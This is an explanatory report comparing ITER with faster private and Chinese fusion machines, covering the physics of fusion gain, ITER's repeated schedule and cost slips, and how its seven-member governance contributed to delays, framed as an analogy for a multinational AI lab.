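# Whether private fusion companies and China are overtaking ITER, and whether a multinational AI lab would fall behind in the same way

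## What a fusion machine must achieve and what overtaking would mean

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. It powers the Sun, and physicists have been trying since the mid-twentieth century to use it to supply electricity to the grid. Their largest experiment is ITER, a machine that seven parties (the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States) are building in the south of France. ITER is years behind its original schedule, and its high-performance operation is now due in 2039. An American company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), is building a much smaller machine called SPARC in Massachusetts, and Chinese researchers are building one called BEST in Hefei. Both should start operating around 2027.

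One company and one country can therefore appear to be overtaking the consortium. Whether they really are matters outside energy too. If shared control by many governments slowed ITER, an AI laboratory that several countries funded and governed together might fall behind its rivals for the same reason. Judging who is ahead takes a little physics, because a fusion machine can be ahead in one respect and far behind in another.

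### Hot fuel in a magnetic ring

The fuel that fuses most easily is a mixture of deuterium and tritium (D–T), two heavy forms of hydrogen. A deuterium nucleus and a tritium nucleus combine to form a helium nucleus (an alpha particle) and a neutron. The products have slightly less mass than the original nuclei. The lost mass is released as energy according to Einstein's equation E = mc², as Tammy Ma of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory explained in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026).

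Nuclei repel one another, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which requires very hot fuel. EUROfusion's *Breaking New Ground*, an account by the consortium of European fusion laboratories, puts the temperature at 150 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature, electrons separate from the nuclei and the fuel becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles. A tokamak uses magnetic fields, which can steer charged particles, to keep the plasma off the walls of a ring-shaped vessel. Coils around the ring make part of the field, and an electric current through the plasma makes the rest.

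The insulation is never perfect, so heat leaks out of the plasma. Physicists measure the leak by the energy-confinement time, which is the energy stored in the plasma divided by the rate at which it escapes. This is different from the length of the pulse, which is how long the plasma lasts. A plasma that loses heat quickly can still last a long time if it is continuously heated, just as a draughty house can stay warm all winter if the boiler keeps running. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025), which compiles published results, lists an energy-confinement time of 0.23 seconds for recent D–T experiments at JET, a European tokamak in England that closed in 2023. The pulses lasted several seconds. EAST, a Chinese tokamak, has kept a plasma going for more than a thousand seconds, but its confinement times in the same tables are around 0.05 seconds.

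The triple product, the usual single measure of how close a plasma is to useful fusion, is the plasma's density multiplied by its temperature and energy-confinement time. A longer confinement time can make up for a lower density, and vice versa, but a higher temperature cannot make up for a shortfall in either. A very hot plasma can therefore have a high triple product without a correspondingly high fusion output, so the temperature should be reported alongside the triple product. Wurzel and Hsu give the tokamak record to TFTR, an American machine whose ions were above 40 keV (over 400 million degrees), although JET came closest to producing as much power as it took in. *Global Fusion Energy Trends*, which the European Union's fusion agency, Fusion for Energy, published in July 2026, gives the record to Japan's JT-60U.

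### Gain, and how far a plasma heats itself

Fusion gain, written Q, is the fusion power divided by the heating power that operators put into the plasma. It doesn't include the electricity that runs the magnets, refrigerators and pumps, or the energy lost in the heating equipment.

Q also fixes how far the plasma keeps itself hot. In a D–T reaction the alpha particle carries one fifth of the energy and the neutron four fifths. The neutron has no charge, so it flies straight through the magnetic field and into the wall. The alpha particle is charged, stays in, and gives up its energy to the fuel around it. If the fusion power is $P$ and the outside heating is $H$, the plasma receives $H + P/5$ in all, and the share that comes from its own reactions is

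$$\frac{P/5}{H + P/5} = \frac{Q}{Q+5},$$

since $Q = P/H$. That makes 17% at Q = 1, 50% at Q = 5 and 67% at Q = 10. Only at ignition, when the outside heating can go to zero and Q is infinite, does the share reach 100%.

Q/(Q+5) is an upper limit on the alpha particles' share of the heating, because it assumes that every alpha particle stays in the plasma long enough to deposit its energy. Some may escape first. *Magneto-HydroDynamic activity and Energetic Particles* (2009) describes an experiment on the American tokamak DIII-D in which more than half of the fast ions from a heating beam escaped.

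Above Q = 5, the plasma's own reactions supply most of its heat, and physicists call it a burning plasma. The US National Academies state that "all fusion reactors require a burning plasma." A hotter and denser core makes more alpha particles, which heat the core further and can also set off instabilities. *Introduction to Stability and Turbulent Transport in Magnetic Confinement Fusion Plasmas* (2025) lists this loop among the main open questions about confinement. No tokamak has yet produced a burning plasma.

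### From first plasma to a plant that pays

Roughly in order of difficulty, the milestones are these.

1. First plasma. The machine makes a plasma at all, usually at low power. This shows that the magnets, vacuum vessel and controls work together.
2. Q above 1. The plasma gives off more fusion power than the heaters put in.
3. A burning plasma, with Q above about 5.
4. High gain held for minutes. Helium builds up and has to come out, fresh fuel has to go in, and the wall has to survive the heat.
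5. Tritium breeding. Tritium is radioactive and scarce, so a plant has to make its own by letting the neutrons strike lithium around the plasma. Each reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and frees one neutron, which leaves almost no room for waste unless some other material multiplies the neutrons.
6. Net electricity. The plant sends out more than it consumes.
7. A plant that pays, which means one that runs most of the year, at a price customers accept.

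A design that works in rapid pulses could operate without long-lasting plasmas, but it would have to achieve high gain reliably over many pulses.

A fusion plant needs a Q well above 1 to produce net electricity. If, for example, a plant turns 40% of its heat into electricity and its heaters deliver 40% of the electricity they draw to the plasma, each megawatt of plasma heating requires 2.5 megawatts of electricity and yields 0.4 × (Q + 1) megawatts. The two are equal at a Q of about 5.3. The plant would need a higher Q to also power its magnet cooling and pumps.

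### The records so far

JET holds the tokamak records for fusion output. In 1997 it produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 26 megawatts of heating, a Q of 0.63. By the formula above, its own reactions supplied about 11% of the plasma's heat. In October 2023, near the end of its operation, it released 69.26 megajoules over six seconds from 0.21 milligrams of fuel, the most energy from any single fusion experiment. EUROfusion compares that to burning two kilograms of coal. Q was lower, at 0.37, because the campaign was meant to rehearse operating conditions for ITER, not to maximize gain.

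No tokamak has reached Q = 1 with D–T fuel. The Q of 1.25 sometimes credited to Japan's JT-60 was calculated from a plasma of deuterium alone, and is what the same plasma would have given with tritium in it, as *Theory and Simulations of Compressional and Global Alfven Eigenmode Stability* (2020) makes clear.

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California fires 192 laser beams at a small metal can, and the X-rays inside crush a capsule of D–T fuel. *Burning plasma achieved in inertial fusion* reported the first burning plasma by any method, and in December 2022 a shot released about one and a half times the laser energy that went in. The record, set on 7 April 2025, is 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). This gain is the fusion energy from a single shot divided by the energy of the laser light,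 and it excludes the electricity that charges the lasers. A tokamak's Q is instead a ratio of powers. NIF's compressed fuel also holds together for only roughly a ten-billionth of a second. NIF has shown that fusion fuel can burn, but its results are weak evidence about whether SPARC or ITER will work.

Different machines lead on duration. WEST, in France, held a hydrogen plasma for 1,337 seconds in February 2025. EAST had managed 1,066 seconds a month earlier. *EAST建成运行20周年 等离子体运行次数超过16万次* (Shuai and Chu, 2026), a Chinese television report on the machine's twentieth anniversary, still listed that as its longest run in high-confinement mode, after earlier steps of 60, 100 and 400 seconds. In high-confinement mode, or H-mode, which physicists identified in 1982, a plasma with enough heating retains its energy more effectively (Lee, 2026, *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About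 Fusion Plasma*). These plasmas were not near the conditions for large fusion output. The best EAST result in Wurzel and Hsu's tables has less than a twentieth of the triple product that JET reached in 2021.

No machine has combined high gain with a long pulse, partly because of hardware. JET had copper coils, which heat up in use and have to cool after each short pulse. EAST and WEST have superconducting coils, which carry current without resistance and can stay on, but both machines are smaller, hold their heat less well, and don't run on tritium. Sustaining the current in the plasma is also difficult. A tokamak normally drives it the way a transformer does, by changing the current in a central coil, but that coil eventually reaches its limit. To go on longer, operators must drive the current with beams or radio waves, which uses power and lowers Q. A high-gain plasma also sends a great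 deal of heat and many neutrons into the wall, which can withstand them far more easily for a few seconds than for many minutes.

Wendelstein 7-X in Germany has come closest to a compromise so far. It is a stellarator, a ring-shaped machine whose twisted coils produce the entire magnetic field, so it doesn't need a current driven through the plasma. In May 2025 it set the triple-product record for long plasmas, at 43 seconds.

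### Three machines and three kinds of lead

The table gives the design figures for ITER and its two nearest rivals, as Fusion for Energy lists them. Radius means the distance from the centre of the ring to the middle of the plasma.

| | ITER | SPARC | BEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 6.2 m | 1.85 m | 3.6 m |
| Magnetic field | 5.3 tesla | 12.2 tesla | 6.15 tesla |
| Target Q | 10; 5 or more in longer pulses | above 2 | 1 or more; about 5 in advanced operation |
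| Pulse length | 300–500 s at Q = 10; about 3,000 s at Q = 5 | about 10 s | 16 s at Q ≈ 5; 50 s at Q ≥ 1; 1,000 s at Q ≈ 0.3 |
| Fusion power | 500 MW | 140 MW | 10–200 MW |
| Start of operations | about 2034 | about 2027 | about 2027 |

SPARC's formal mission is Q above 2, but its designers' models predict much more, and *Simulations of internal kink modes and sawtooth crashes for SPARC baseline-like scenarios* (2026) gives a predicted Q of about 10. The 140 megawatts in SPARC's column correspond to that prediction. SPARC has 25 megawatts of heating, so at Q = 2 it would produce at most 50 megawatts. At Q = 10 the plasma is burning, meaning that it supplies most of its own heat, while at Q = 2 it supplies only 29%. SPARC's strong magnets allow it to be small.

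The weakest sense of "overtaking" is starting earlier. On the published dates, SPARC and BEST will both start about seven years before ITER, so either could be delayed by years and still start first. But a first plasma only tests whether a machine has been assembled correctly. JT-60SA, a large tokamak that the European Union and Japan built at Naka, made its first plasma in 2023, and in 2026 its operators were still preparing for the next round of experiments. ITER's own plan leaves five years between the start of operations and high performance. BEST is due to make its first plasma in late 2027 or early 2028, and China's roadmap puts Q = 1 around 2030.

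A more interesting claim is that the rivals will reach the same physics result earlier, but whether they will depends on the result. If it is Q above 1 in a tokamak, or a burning plasma, SPARC and BEST would be about a decade ahead of ITER's 2039 date, provided they perform as the models predict. If it is Q = 10 held for 400 seconds, neither machine can achieve it. SPARC's ten-second pulse is long enough to show that the gain is real, because with a projected energy-confinement time of 0.77 seconds, the plasma would replace its heat about 13 times. But it is too short to show how a wall, an exhaust and a fuel supply behave after minutes of operation. At full performance, one ITER pulse would release about 200,000 megajoules of fusion energy, compared with about 1,400 for one SPARC pulse. BEST can run for 1,000 seconds, but only at a Q of about 0.3.

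The third meaning, and probably the one most people have in mind, is reaching usable electricity earlier. ITER cannot be overtaken in this sense because it has no turbine and its members are building it to study burning plasmas. The fair comparison is between the pilot plants that companies and governments have announced and the demonstration plants, such as Europe's DEMO, whose designers are waiting for ITER's results. Fusion for Energy finds that the announced pilot-plant dates cluster between about 2033 and 2040. *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (Banks, 2026) reports that about 70% of fusion firms expect private fusion to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s, though firms that depend on investors have an incentive to be optimistic. Fusion for Energy warns that many such dates are developers' targets that nobody has independently checked. The agency buys Europe's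 share of ITER and so has an interest of its own, but the warning is sound because no machine now running has bred its own tritium supply or produced net electricity. SPARC and BEST could both succeed completely without doing either.

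## ITER: its design, its delays and where construction stands

At their Geneva summit in November 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev proposed to Ronald Reagan that the Soviet Union and the United States develop fusion power together. The European Community and Japan joined them, and engineers from all four parties began a joint design in 1988. Ten years later they had a plan for a machine with a radius of about eight metres that would produce 1,500 megawatts and reach ignition. The governments would not pay for it. The United States withdrew, and the others asked the engineers to design one that would cost about half as much.

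The engineers finished the smaller design in 2001, and it is essentially the machine now under construction in the south of France. The United States rejoined the project in 2003, China and South Korea joined the same year, and India joined in 2005. Europe and Japan both wanted to host the project. In 2005 Japan agreed to let Europe host it in exchange for concessions that included European help with JT-60SA, the tokamak at Naka. The seven members signed the ITER Agreement in Paris in November 2006.

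ITER's main goal is a Q of 10, which means producing 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating for at least 400 seconds. Even with a turbine, it would have no electricity to spare. According to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026), the plant may draw a further 300 megawatts of electricity while it runs. A turbine with 40% efficiency would generate only 200 megawatts of electricity from 500 megawatts of heat.

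### Why the machine is so large

The plasma pressure that a magnetic field can hold rises with the square of the field's strength, and at a given temperature the fusion power from each cubic metre rises with the square of the pressure. Doubling the field therefore allows up to sixteen times as much power from the same volume. A stronger field also keeps heat in better because it bends the particles into tighter spirals, so each collision or eddy moves them a shorter distance towards the wall.

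ITER's designers would therefore have liked a strong field, but the coils set a limit. The main coils use niobium-tin, a superconductor that works only within a few degrees of absolute zero and carries less and less current as the field around it grows. The designers allowed a maximum of about 11.8 tesla at the winding. The plasma gets much less than that, because the field inside a ring of coils weakens in proportion to the distance from the ring's central axis. The point of strongest field on ITER's coils is about 2.8 metres from the axis and the middle of the plasma is 6.2 metres from it, which gives

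$$11.8 \times \frac{2.8}{6.2} \approx 5.3 \text{ tesla.}$$

The designers also could not move the coils much closer to the plasma, because the gap of about 1.4 metres between them has to hold the vessel wall and the steel and water that protect the superconductor from neutrons.

The main way left to improve confinement, with the field more or less fixed, was to make the plasma bigger, since heat takes longer to leak out of a larger body. ITER's vacuum vessel is therefore more than 19 metres across, with an interior volume of 1,400 cubic metres. Physicists had discovered high-temperature superconductors (HTS), which tolerate much stronger fields, in 1986, but in 2001 no manufacturer could supply enough HTS tape of the quality that a large fusion magnet needs. By the time manufacturers could, ITER's members had divided up the work on the niobium-tin coils and were making them.

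### Four schedules

The members have worked to four main schedules since 2006. The last column shows the cost expected at the time of each one. These figures can't be compared directly, because they use prices from different years and cover different things.

| Plan | First plasma or start of research | D–T operation | Cost estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER Agreement, 2006 | 2016 | early 2020s | €5.9 billion, whole project |
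| First baseline, July 2010 | late 2019 | 2027 | €6.6 billion, Europe's share of construction (2008 prices) |
| Second baseline, November 2016 | December 2025 | 2035 | about €20 billion, whole project; €18.2 billion, Europe's outlay to 2035 (2017 prices) |
| "Baseline 2024", proposed June 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | €25.8 billion, Europe's deliveries (2024 prices) |

The whole-project costs and the 2016 start date come from *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026). World Nuclear News calls 2018 the original target for first plasma. The project used that date for a while between the agreement and the first baseline.

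All four plans set the start of operation nine or ten years after the members or their managers drew them up. Between 2006 and 2024, the promised start moved back by eighteen years, so it was as far away in 2024 as it had been in 2006.

### What changed in 2024

The 2025 and 2034 dates refer to different events, so the nine years between them don't measure the delay. In the 2016 plan, first plasma was to be a brief, low-current test in a half-built machine. Workers would then have reopened the machine and continued building for another decade, with periods of experiments in between. This is why Research Professional News (2018) reported that ITER would make its first plasma by the end of 2025 and that construction would finish in 2035.

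Such a test would have taught physicists very little, and crews would have spent time preparing for it and then undoing that work. Once the pandemic and defects in large components had already ruled out 2025, ITER's managers dropped the test. They proposed to install more of the interior first, so that the machine could do research as soon as it was switched on. They also wanted to merge assembly stages and test more components before installing them, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline*.

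Under the new plan, research starts in 2034 with ordinary hydrogen and moves on to deuterium in 2035. The fairest comparison with the 2016 plan uses milestones that appear in both. Full magnet strength has slipped by three years, from 2033 to 2036, and D–T operation by four, from 2035 to 2039. These are long delays for a plan that was eight years old, but each is less than half of the headline figure. Operators will raise the power in steps after tritium operation begins in 2039, so a full pulse at Q = 10 will probably come later.

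Under the new plan, the wall facing the plasma will have a surface of tungsten instead of beryllium, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings* (2025). Tungsten is safer to work with and cheaper in the long run, but tungsten atoms that stray into the plasma radiate its heat away. The operators will therefore need more heating, including 48 additional gyrotrons (devices that heat the plasma with microwaves). To save money, the managers have also shrunk the building where workers will handle radioactive parts, and the smaller building is meant to serve until 2050.

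The members have not formally adopted Baseline 2024. In June 2024 the ITER Council, on which all seven members sit, took note of it and let the project use it as a working plan. In November 2024 the council endorsed the "overall approach" and asked for lower risks and costs (ITER, 2024). ITER (2026) reported in June that the council was pleased with progress under the plan, but announced no formal approval. The last formally approved baseline is therefore the one from 2016, and ITER has already missed the first date in that baseline.

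The missing approval could cause legal problems. The ITER Agreement runs for 35 years, until 2042, only three years after tritium operation is due to begin. The council can extend it by ten years, to 2052, but the new plan runs to 2059, so the members would need a further agreement to cover the last seven years. A French decree of 2012 also requires the machine to be in operation before April 2037, which leaves a margin of about three years. The auditors list both deadlines as risks because members might refuse the extension or France might let the decree lapse.

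### Why there is no agreed total cost

Europe covers about 45% of the construction costs and each of the other six members about 9%. Members pay mostly in kind, by delivering components that their domestic agencies buy from manufacturers at home. The percentages are based on values that the members assigned to each component when they divided up the work, in a special accounting unit tied to the 1989 dollar. A member that delivers a component gets credit for its assigned value, whatever the member paid its manufacturers. The real price of the same coil might be very different in Japan and in China, and some members don't publish what they paid, so nobody can calculate the total actual cost from these accounts.

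Estimates of ITER's cost differ by a factor of about three. In 2018 a senior US Department of Energy official told a Senate committee that ITER would cost $65 billion. ITER's management disputed this and stood by a figure of about $22 billion. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) still gives €22 billion for the whole project, citing the trade service NucNet. That is certainly too low as an estimate of what governments will spend, because Europe alone expects to spend more.

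Europe's estimate of its own costs is the best documented. At the end of 2024, Fusion for Energy estimated that delivering everything Europe owes the project would cost €25.8 billion, a figure the European Court of Auditors highlighted in its report. The estimate a year earlier was €21.2 billion. Part of the difference comes from a change of price year, but in constant 2024 prices the estimate still rose by €4.2 billion, or nearly a fifth.

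Much of the €4.2 billion one-year increase in Europe's estimated costs came from older delays that the previous estimate had left out. The auditors had already criticised that estimate as much too low, because Fusion for Energy was still using the 2016 milestones long after it was clear that ITER would miss them. Supply problems after the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine explain little of the increase. Fusion for Energy puts their total effect at €246 million in 2008 prices.

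Dividing Fusion for Energy's estimate of €25.8 billion by Europe's 45% share gives a total cost of about €57 billion for ITER. This figure is only a hint that the total is far above €22 billion, because it is doubtful that every member pays European prices or that the estimate covers exactly the same items as the 45% share.

Older figures are easy to misread in the same way. Research Professional News reported that construction costs had risen by more than €5 billion, or 82%, since 2010. Those numbers fit Europe's share, which started at €6.6 billion, not the whole project. The third row of the table contains another mismatch, since 45% of €20 billion is €9 billion, about half of the €18.2 billion the European Commission expected to spend. The Commission's figure also covered related activities and ran to 2035.

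### The machine in December 2026

Construction is going better than at any time in the past decade. The centre of the machine is the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the plasma. It comes in nine wedge-shaped sectors, each more than 14 metres tall and 440 tonnes in weight. South Korea made four and Europe five, after South Korea took over two of Europe's in 2016. South Korea delivered its last sector in November 2024. Europe's first arrived at about the same time and its last in the autumn of 2026, sixteen years after work on the European sectors began. World Nuclear News describes that sector as the last of ITER's large components to reach the site.

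Before crews lower a sector into the pit where the tokamak will stand, they join it to a thermal shield and two of the main magnet coils. The resulting module weighs about 1,100 tonnes, and crews must position its parts to within millimetres. They first lowered a module into the pit in May 2022 but removed it 14 months later for repair (ITER, *Sector module insertion*). They started again in April 2025, and the sixth module was in place on 28 July 2026, almost six months early, according to ITER (2026).

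The seventh module followed on 25–26 November and was the most awkward to install so far, because it had to fit between two modules already in place. Voltgrid News reports that the side clearance fell to 48 millimetres. The seven modules cover 280 of the ring's 360 degrees, and only sectors 2 and 3 are missing. In July ITER brought the date for the last module forward from December 2027 to mid-2027, and its assembly manager, Jens Reich, now expects to finish by early spring. Crews have also stacked all six modules of the central solenoid, the coil that drives the current in the plasma. NEI Magazine reports that they added the sixth in June 2026.

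The crews have clearly learned from practice. They took 18 months to assemble their first module in 2021 and 2022, and in 2026 they installed the sixth and seventh within four months of each other, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the crews prepare modules in parallel. At the end of November 2026 they were ahead of Baseline 2024 but behind ITER's faster schedule for the year. After the fourth module went in at the end of January, the American Nuclear Society's *Godzilla is helping ITER prepare for tokamak assembly* noted that ITER had scheduled four more for 2026, and by the end of November the crews had installed three of them.

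### What remains, and what six months are worth

Once the nine modules are standing in a circle, crews must align their sectors and weld them into a single airtight ring to form the vacuum vessel. Hochwarth (2026), in *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang*, estimates that this will take about 30 months. If welding starts in mid-2027, it will end around the start of 2030. Twelve robots will weld at the same time and use more than ten tonnes of filler metal. The main danger is that the 19-metre-wide ring will warp, because welds shrink as they cool and pull on the surrounding steel.

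After welding, crews will install the wall panels, the exhaust system and other interior parts, which will bring the vessel from 5,200 tonnes to 8,500. In early 2026, the machine that will carry the wall panels into position was still being designed. Crews also have to install the extra heating, cool the magnets and test everything together. They have roughly four years for all this, between the end of welding and the start of research in 2034.

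ITER (2025) reported that the project scored above 1.0 on two standard indices in both 2024 and 2025. The first divides the value of the work done by the value of the work planned for that date, and the second divides it by what the work cost. Scores above 1.0 mean that the project is slightly ahead of schedule and slightly under budget. However, the planned values come from Baseline 2024, which ITER's managers wrote after the earlier delays, so the scores don't count those delays.

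The six months gained are an eighth of the four years by which D–T operation slipped between the last two plans, and about 3% of the eighteen years since the original start date. The crews could also lose them again during welding, which nobody has done at this scale. In November 2018, two years into the previous plan, first plasma was officially still due at the end of 2025, seven years later, and the auditors were warning of further delays. Two and a half years into the current plan, the start of research is again between seven and eight years away.

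The one real difference from 2018 is that all the large parts of the core are now on site, so a late delivery from one member's factory can no longer hold up the assembly of the vessel. This makes the 2034 date more believable than the 2025 date was.

### Europe plans for both ITER and its rivals

The EU, ITER's largest funder, has started to plan around the delay. On 2 December 2026 the European Commission published the EU's first fusion strategy. *欧盟发布首份核聚变能源战略* (张 and 朱, 2026) reports that the Commission will continue to support ITER and proposes money for building and running it in the EU's 2028–2034 budget. But the Commission also wants two new facilities, a magnetic fusion pilot plant and a laser fusion centre, to test the technology of future power plants. The European Commission's *First EU Fusion Strategy seeks to deliver a Moonshot ambition* (2026) describes them as parallel and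 complementary to ITER. Neither would generate electricity, and both are due to open in the early 2030s, before ITER is due to start its research.

The Commission also wants the rules, industrial support and finance for commercial fusion plants in place by 2034, and it expects private companies to build most of the first plants. If it meets that date, Europe will have these in place about five years before ITER burns any tritium. For decades, European planners had assumed that ITER's results would come first and a demonstration plant would follow. The auditors had warned a year earlier that delays to ITER's milestones, together with competition from fusion projects outside the EU, could make ITER less relevant.

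Europe's fusion funding lags well behind its plans. A new partnership with industry will get about €150 million until 2027, and the Commission expects interested member states to pay for the pilot plant and the laser centre. Ekaterina Zaharieva, the commissioner for research, has acknowledged that even doubling the budget of Euratom, the EU's nuclear research programme, would not be enough. The Commission has not yet chosen a site for either facility, so their opening dates are at least as doubtful as ITER's.

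## Whether ITER's consortium governance caused its delays

The usual explanation for ITER's delays is that seven governments are building one machine. *Iterative processes*, a commentary from around 2014 republished by IFPiLM, a Polish plasma-physics institute, blames leadership and project management for hobbling ITER from the start, rather than physics or large-scale engineering. If this fully explained the delays, one country or one company could have built the same machine roughly on time.

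Shared control delayed ITER by years, mostly before 2015, but the evidence doesn't show that it was the only cause of the delays. Two national fusion machines, one German and one American, also took about twice as long as planned, and a European consortium finished a large tokamak on schedule in 1983.

### Seven buyers for one machine

ITER's members pay mostly in kind because each wants its own companies to learn how to build fusion plants. Their treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), requires each member to contribute through a domestic agency. The ITER Organization, the central staff in France, writes the specification for a component and signs an arrangement with the agency. The agency then invites bids and signs a contract with a manufacturer, which has no contract with the ITER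 Organization.

Robert Iotti, an American nuclear engineer who chaired the ITER Council in 2014, told a committee of the US Congress that the director-general is responsible for designing, licensing, building and running the whole plant, but has no direct control over the agencies, which hold the money (*Testimony (Written Statement) of Robert C. Iotti*, 2014).

The members have divided the work on some components very finely. The exhaust system at the bottom of the vessel consists of 54 steel cassettes. According to ITER's director-general in *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* (Barabaschi, 2025), Japan makes the outer targets, Europe makes the inner targets and cassette bodies, and Russia makes the domes. A consortium in China then assembles the cassettes and ships them to France.

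Dividing the work doesn't always slow it down. ITER needed almost 700 tonnes of niobium-tin strand for its magnets, and before ITER the world made about 15 tonnes a year. Nine suppliers working for six members raised production to a peak of 100 tonnes a year and finished in about eight years. One country might have managed the same expansion, but it would have had to pay for all of it.

Strand suits this arrangement because a factory can test each length on its own. But the members also divided up the sectors of the vacuum vessel, which have to fit one another. Bernard Bigot, who became director-general in March 2015, used the vessel as his main example of what was wrong. At that time Europe was to make seven sectors and South Korea two. Bigot pointed out in *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion* that the two contractors used different manufacturing techniques and tolerance margins, and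 that each had to build and test its own mock-ups. The central staff then had to join the sectors. Bigot estimated that arguments over modifications had already cost tens of millions of euros.

### How one design change travels through the system

Suppose engineers in France discover that a cooling pipe needs a larger opening in a steel part that a manufacturer in one member country has already started making. Before the 2015 reforms, the change would have gone roughly like this.

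1. The central engineers write a change request and work out which neighbouring parts it affects. Several other members may be making those.
2. The engineers can't instruct the manufacturer, so they ask the domestic agency. The agency asks the manufacturer for a new price and delivery date.
3. The agency checks whether it can afford the change. Its government sets its budget, usually a year at a time, and has not planned for this. Iotti told Congress that such conflicts were very frequent: the central staff considered a change essential and the agency did not have the funds.
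4. Everyone argues about who should pay. The agency may be entitled to compensation from the ITER Organization, which means from all seven members, and some of them may think the change unnecessary. In Physics Today's *New ITER head is confident the fusion energy project will succeed*, Iotti recalls "interminable discussions" that could last for months. Bigot said in 2015 that some had gone on for six years.
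5. If nobody gives way, the dispute goes to the ITER Council, which normally meets twice a year.
6. Once the members agree, the agency amends its contract, and the manufacturer may have to repeat its mock-ups and quality checks. The agencies responsible for the neighbouring parts go back to the second step.

A company building the same machine would still have to pay the manufacturer and redraw the neighbouring parts, but one project manager with a reserve fund could settle steps 3 to 5 in an afternoon. ITER had no such fund, and Bigot called it naive not to have set one up much earlier. He considered a reserve of about 20% of fabrication costs normal for an industrial project.

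Requiring everyone's agreement also makes an objection likely even when each member is fairly easy-going. If each of the seven objected to one proposal in ten, and did so independently, the share of proposals that met at least one objection would be

$$1 - 0.9^7 \approx 52\%.$$

Real objections aren't independent, because a costly change annoys several members at once. The true share would therefore be lower, even if each member objected as often as assumed.

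The treaty requires unanimity only on a list of matters that includes the total budget, the division of costs and the choice of director-general. On most other matters, including the annual update of the project plan, the members must try to reach consensus. If they fail, the council can vote, with each member's vote weighted by its contribution. Transferring a component from one member to another also requires the consent of the members concerned.

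In practice the council hardly used this freedom. It acted only on unanimous decisions, according to Science (2014). *Fusion Energy* (2014), a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office, describes the same habit. American officials had written papers proposing a better schedule and stronger management but had never formally put them to the council, because earlier chairs postponed arguments about delays and ran meetings mainly to preserve consensus. The paralysis was therefore partly a matter of custom, but members had a reason to seek consensus, since an outvoted member still controlled its own agency's money and could deliver late.

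### What the assessors found in 2013

The treaty requires an independent assessment of ITER's management every two years, and gives the assessor full access to staff, books and records. The third assessment, in 2013, was by far the harshest. William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led it with Charles Shank of the University of California, Berkeley, and T. J. Glauthier, a former US deputy energy secretary, according to Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014).

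The council restricted the report to a small group of managers and council members, but the *New Yorker* obtained and published the executive summary. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) quotes the assessors' warning that the project "is in a malaise and could drift out of control." The assessors also described ITER's leadership as weak and lacking urgency.

The assessors criticised the council first, for leaving many of the 2009 assessment's recommendations undone. They blamed its reliance on consensus, which led it to avoid or delay hard decisions. An Indian team had raised many of the same problems in 2011. The assessors wanted members to debate difficult questions openly and decide them even without consensus.

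The central organisation had its own failings. GAO reports that senior managers insisted on keeping the official schedule when their staff had drawn up more realistic ones, and that staff could not openly challenge it. The official date for first plasma remained 2020 while American officials were privately planning for 2023. *Status Report of the ITER Project* (Motojima, 2013) shows that the project met only about 52% of the milestones in its reference schedule between August 2012 and August 2013. Osamu Motojima, then the director-general, acknowledged in the same slides that the tokamak building was 23 months late.

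Other problems came directly from the bargain between governments. The nationalities of managers and staff had to reflect each member's share of the funding, which left ITER with too many senior managers. "Inefficiencies were built in with the full consent of the parties," Iotti told Science. When the central staff and an agency disagreed, the agency sometimes bypassed the staff by going through its country's council delegates. Japan had won the right to name the first director-general as consolation for losing the contest to host ITER, and the partners let it name the second, Motojima, as well. Motojima complained that he sometimes could not appoint the best-qualified people regardless of nationality. Iotti replied that Motojima had that power but did not always resist the political pressure.

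The assessors made 11 recommendations and warned that adopting only a few would achieve little. They wanted a new director-general sooner, fewer senior managers, a realistic schedule and less bureaucracy. They also asked for stronger systems engineering (making separately designed parts work together) and for the interests of the central staff and the agencies to be more closely aligned. In February 2014 the council unanimously approved reforms in response to all 11 recommendations.

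This is strong evidence that ITER was badly run, but weaker evidence about why it was late. The council had asked three Americans to assess ITER's management, and they found problems with it. They had good access, and Motojima and the council accepted their recommendations, so there is little reason to doubt the facts. But outsiders know the report mainly from its summary, and the published findings don't include an estimate of how many months of delay each problem caused. Timid leaders and schedules that staff are afraid to question are also common in single-country projects.

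Europe's agency, Fusion for Energy, had similar internal trouble. The European Union, ITER's largest member, is itself a group of governments. Consultants at Ernst & Young told the European Parliament in 2013 that the agency's decision-making was "cumbersome" and "ill-adapted", and that the agency had not been fit for operation when it became autonomous in 2007, according to Research Professional News' *Bad Iter management puts project at risk, warns report* (2013).

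### How much of the extra cost came from delay

GAO's audit of the American share gives a rare breakdown of causes, although it concerns money more than time. In 2008 the US Department of Energy expected to spend at most $2.2 billion on its contribution, and by August 2013 it expected to spend $3.9 billion. GAO lists these additions:

| Reason for the increase | Amount | Share of additions |
|---|---|---|
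| Better knowledge of what the hardware would cost | $770 million | 32% |
| Larger reserve against risks | $681 million | 29% |
| Delays, both international and American | $544 million | 23% |
| Larger cash payments to the ITER Organization | $348 million | 15% |
| Extra hardware that the United States took on | $39 million | 2% |

The additions total about $2.4 billion, more than the net rise, because the new estimate left out a $667 million allowance that was in the old one. The largest addition came from engineers finding out what the parts would really cost as they completed the designs, which has little to do with consortium politics. The reserve and the cash payments partly reflect the longer schedule, so 23% is a low estimate of what delay cost the United States.

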